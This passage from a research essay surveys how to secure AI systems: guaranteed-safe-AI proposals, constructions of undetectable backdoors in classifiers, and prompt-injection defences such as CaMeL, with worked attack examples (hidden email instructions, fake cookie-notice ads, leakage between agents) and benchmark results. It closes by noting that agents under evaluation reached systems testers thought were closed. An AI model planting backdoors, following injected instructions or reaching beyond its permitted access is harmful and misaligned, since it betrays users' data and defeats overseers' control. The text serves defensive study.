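Every result so far leaves out the world in which the model acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious programme that includes it. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Worden's guardrail, which contains a world model, is a similar idea.

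For a self-driving lorry, the world model might cover braking distances and the movements of nearby cars, and the specification might require that the lorry never come within two metres of another vehicle. For the email assistant, the specification could require that no text from a private message reach an address outside the company. The world model and the specification are both much harder to write for a chatbot that gives personal advice.

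The main objection is that the verifier only connects the other two parts. Nobody can prove that the world model matches the world or that the specification captures what people meant by safety. Herley and van Oorschot made the same point about proofs in cryptography, and Spectre showed that it applies to the seL4 proofs. A critic could add that a complete world model is infeasible. Even *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which recommends research on such models, says they "remain challenging to construct".

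Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model only has to include the effects that matter to the specification, in as much detail as the use requires, and should make cautious assumptions where possible. Engineers who don't know how well the lorry's brakes will work in the rain can assume the longest plausible braking distance, and the guarantee then holds for every shorter one. The definition also allows several world models or specifications, so the engineers could require a proof under each of three competing models of how other drivers behave.

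I think this is a good reply when the cautious direction is clear, as with braking distance, where longer is always worse. It is much less clear with text, because a blunt warning could save one reader and frighten another into doing something foolish. A world model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out nearly every sentence. A cautious world model also doesn't fix a specification that leaves something out. Böhme's cycle of attack and repair could fill such gaps over time, but only if people can survive the failures and learn from them.

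*The Singapore Consensus* also describes a way to avoid proving things about the network. If the network has learned something that people could write as a program, developers can extract that program and verify it instead. A physicist can write a program to steer a rocket, but can't write down how they recognise their mother's face. Much of what language models are good at seems closer to recognising a face.

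### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

If the usual assumptions of cryptography are correct, there are also limits on what anyone will ever be able to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes a company that hires a dishonest trainer to train a classifier. The trainer wants a backdoor, a secret way to alter an input so that the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants.

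Their first result applies to any model and uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the trainer chose. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the model without that component. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which nobody knows how to do in a practical amount of time. This result is about black-box tests, and someone who could read the weights might well notice the signature checker. Srivastava's theorem about secret triggers depends on a similar trick.

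The second result covers white-box inspection and is much narrower. It applies only to specific training methods in which the trainer draws a large set of features at random and then learns how to combine them. A dishonest trainer can tamper with the draw so that the features contain a backdoor but still look random. Even someone with the full network and all the training data can't efficiently distinguish the tampered network from an honest one. Language models learn their features instead of drawing them at random and leaving them fixed, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this thoroughly in a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, which is fair for black-box tests but too general for inspection of the weights.

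For the networks it does cover, the second result limits proofs as well as tests. Suppose an efficient procedure could read an honest network and prove that it had no such backdoor. The procedure could never prove this about a network with a backdoor, because the statement would be false, so its success would distinguish the two kinds. The theorem rules out any efficient way to do this, so the procedure must nearly always fail on honest networks too.

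Randomized smoothing's guarantee holds for any classifier, including one built by an enemy, so a secret alteration smaller than the certified radius can't change the vote. For larger alterations, the company's best protection is to control the training. In the second construction, the trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheat only in the random draw. A company that supplied the random numbers and checked that the trainer used them would prevent this cheating without having to find anything in the weights.

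## Security claims that rest on the surrounding system

A company that builds an email assistant can assume that some hostile email will mislead the model, and design the rest of the software so that a misled model can't do much damage. This approach doesn't require the company to prove anything about the network inside the assistant.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C recommended this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the website of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page, such as the one for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. A language model has no such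 separation, because it receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens.

David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix of this kind for prompt injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. The argument isn't a proof, because training might still teach a model to keep instructions and data apart reliably. But nobody has shown that it can, and Herley's asymmetry implies that no number of passed tests would show it. A developer who assumes that the model will remain confusable loses some usefulness, but no security, if that assumption turns out to be too pessimistic.

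The centre advises limiting the system's actions with ordinary software, whose behaviour doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For example, while a model processes text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do nothing that the stranger couldn't do directly. Developers should also log failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. David C says that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

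### One request, step by step

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is a detailed design of this kind. It builds on a pattern with two language models that Simon Willison suggested in 2023. Willison explains the design using a similar request in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last email." The first model, called the privileged model, sees this sentence and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program with five steps:

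1. Fetch Bob's last email.
2. Ask the second model which document the email requests.
3. Ask the second model which address Bob wants it sent to.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send the document to that address.

The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email but has no tools. It can only return text, such as a name or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each answer without showing it to the privileged model.

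Suppose an attacker hides a line in the email telling the assistant to forward the user's last ten messages to an outside address. The quarantined model may be completely deceived, but it can't send anything, and none of the five steps forwards those messages, so the attack fails however persuasive the wording is.

A better attack is a line that gives the attacker's address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model returns that address, and step 5 sends the document to the attacker without any change to the plan. Willison's original pattern had this flaw, as he acknowledges, and CaMeL fixes it by labelling data. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and anything calculated from that value inherits the label. Here the document's label lists the user, Bob and two colleagues as permitted readers, and the address's label shows that it came from an email. Before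 step 5, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that allows the transfer only if the recipient may read the document. The attacker isn't on the list, so the interpreter blocks the transfer or asks the user to approve it.

### What the guarantee covers

The fixed plan gives the system a property called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining the system's actions to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. The policies add a second property, that no action breaks a stated rule about who may receive which data.

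Together these make a security claim in the strict sense. The attacker can write anything in the material the assistant reads but can't change the user's request, and the harm is an action outside the plan or a transfer that a policy forbids. The claim covers every email such an attacker could write, whereas the certificates for networks mostly covered a few changed words. It also holds even if no one can explain why the quarantined model obeys hostile instructions.

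The two properties don't guarantee that the text is right. If the hidden line names a different document that Bob is also allowed to read, the policy above lets the assistant send him the wrong file. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. An attacker who controls a calendar entry can't add a step to the plan, but can rewrite the message the boss receives.

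A fixed plan also protects only against the actions it leaves out. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on a task that asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore pick any action without changing the plan. The attack worked twice in runs with the policies switched off.

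### Two kinds of zero

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks on assistants made of several agents, which are models that can use tools. They used a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in what an assistant reads during ordinary tasks. They tested each model on 949 combinations of task and attack. Their design, multi-CaMeL, extends CaMeL to agents that pass work to one another.

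| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The two zero success rates for GPT-5.5 support different claims. The first is a test result that, by the rule of three, puts the success rate of similar attacks below about 0.3%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than the model's resistance to better ones. They note that participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model included. In the second case, there is reason to expect new attacks to fail too, because text from outside can't reach the model that writes the plan, so the test mainly checks whether the programmers built the design correctly.

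### The price in finished tasks

Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it keeps performance on AgentDojo comparable while stopping nearly all attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the assistant completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. Without any such defence, four of the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested on AgentDojo completed between 73% and 89% of those tasks. The models and set-ups differed, so this comparison is only rough.

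Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the policies were on. In the banking part of AgentDojo, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts with its policies and about twice as many without them. They also cite a test on Slack messaging tasks in which another system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. A CaMeL score is therefore hard to interpret without the policy settings.

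A secure assistant should refuse some of the lost tasks. If a user asks the assistant to pay whatever bill is in a file that an outsider could have changed, any assistant that completes the task has trusted the outsider. The TypeGuard paper makes the same point about its own results and suggests asking the user to confirm such steps. But Debenedetti and colleagues warn that people who have to approve too many actions stop reading them, and that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

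The fixed plan itself also makes agents fail more tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched all policies off and tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planner hadn't foreseen what the assistant would find. If Bob's email says that the document has moved to another folder, an ordinary assistant looks there, but CaMeL does so only if the plan already has a branch for it. The smaller drop for the strongest models suggests that better planners will fail less often, though the trend wasn't perfectly regular.

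Planning ahead is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write out in advance what to do for each screen it might encounter. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The researchers report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded (62 of 109 tasks). On the first attempt alone, 31 tasks succeeded, or 28%.

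### Six patterns for narrower assistants

An assistant with a narrow job is often easier to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

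| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through outside documents, since the model doesn't read them |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get that one document misjudged |
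| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The plan is a program, as in CaMeL | The same, unless a policy blocks the result |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, before the deletion |

For example, an assistant might be asked to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file might be wrongly sent to accounts, which an attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake invoice, but it can't make the assistant open or send anything else.

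Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant loses little by following a fixed plan, because a stranger's message should rarely decide which actions to take. But they note that a hostile email could still make the quarantined model hide private information in its draft reply, using characters that don't appear on the screen. A careful user could read and approve the draft without noticing. CaMeL's labels could stop this if the reply drew on data the recipient isn't allowed to read, but the simpler dual LLM pattern has no such check.

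### Gaps between the parts

All this depends on CaMeL tracking information wherever it flows, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps through which a secret can leak. The first is in the interpreter, and programmers have known about the underlying problem since the 1970s. Suppose a program sets two public variables, A and B, to "yes". If the user's bank balance is above a threshold, it changes A to "no". If A is still "yes", it changes B to "no". Finally, if B is "yes", it emails an outsider.

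When the balance is high, the program changes A, and the interpreter correctly labels A as secret. The program then skips the line that would have changed B, and B keeps its public label because the interpreter labels only the changes that happen. But B is "yes" only because the balance is high, so the email reveals that it is. A hostile email can't insert these lines into the program, because only the privileged model writes programs. The flaw matters more if that model writes something similar by accident, or if the user pastes hostile text into the request.

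The second gap is outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again, and whether each attempt is blocked can depend on a secret. A single outcome reveals very little, but with unlimited attempts an attacker could recover the whole secret bit by bit.

CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. The proof is about labels and programs, so it doesn't have to describe what the language model computes.

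Agents that call other agents create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The first agent coordinated the work, the second read the database and the third sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents correctly treated this instruction as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request, including the hidden instruction, as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. The system failed even though each agent followed a plan based on what it took to be its user's request. In multi-CaMeL, agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and the interpreter refuses any instruction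 that contains data from a tool.

Policies that check actions one at a time can also miss violations that appear only across several actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a security team must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. CaMeL has no natural way to express this rule because it checks each action separately. CaMeLoT instead converts the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before anything runs. If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives that path and revises the plan. Because the check allows for loops running any number of times, it catches violations inside loops but may reject a safe plan. The check is practical because the plan is a short program, whereas proofs about the network itself quickly become unmanageable.

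### When the text is the harm

Even a perfect interpreter can't determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. Garby and colleagues attacked their own agent 1,296 times on the banking tasks, and two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could avoid this only by refusing to act on any such file, which would make it less useful, or by noticing that the new bill looked suspicious, which again depends on the model's judgement.

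Foerster and colleagues found a similar problem with what appears on the screen. Their agent's plans often include a step to close a website's cookie notice. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among actions that the plan already allows. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but attackers could beat both defences.

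These designs offer even less protection against someone who asks a chatbot how to make a poison. The attacker is the user, whose request CaMeL trusts, and the harmful output is the answer itself, so there is no transfer to block. A developer can restrict who may use the model or filter its replies, but filters that judge text by its meaning have the limits that Glukhov and colleagues described.

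### Why people trust ciphers

In cryptography, a security claim can earn wide trust without a proof. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's internet traffic, yet nobody has proved it unbreakable or knows how to prove this for any practical cipher with a short, reusable key. The US government adopted it in 2001 after an open contest in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. In the decades since, the best published attacks on the full cipher have been only slightly faster than trying every key.

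The main evidence here is a long record of failed attacks. That record is persuasive for reasons that don't carry over to language models, so it doesn't show that experiment is enough to support a claim that a language model is secure.

Cryptographers agree on what counts as a break. In one standard test, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one and has to say which it was. An attacker who can do this noticeably more than half the time has broken the scheme. Researchers have no comparable definition of a harmful answer, and they have not even settled on a definition of a universal jailbreak.

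The AES cipher stays the same, so an attack that failed in 2005 is still evidence about its security today. Companies replace or retrain their language models every few months, so much of the evidence from earlier attacks is about models no longer in use.

Many cryptographic systems depend on the same few assumptions. Cryptographers can often prove that anyone who breaks a protocol could also break its cipher, or solve a famous problem such as factoring very large numbers. Researchers can then concentrate on attacking those few ciphers and problems. Nobody knows a short list of assumptions that would imply a language model resists jailbreaks, so researchers have to test each new kind of prompt separately.

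A system with a good security record can still be insecure. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a new encryption standard, in about an hour on a single processor core, although cryptographers had studied the idea behind it for more than ten years.

A system like CaMeL comes closer to this standing than the model inside it does. A break is clearly defined as an action outside the plan or against a policy. The interpreter can stay the same when the company changes models. The assumptions are few enough to list: the privileged model receives only trusted text, the interpreter tracks labels correctly, the policies match their writers' intent, and nothing bypasses the interpreter. But people have been attacking such systems only since 2025, and they have already found gaps in the tracking and between agents. The last assumption also needs testing, because in 2026 AI agents under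 evaluation reached external systems that the testers had thought were closed to them.
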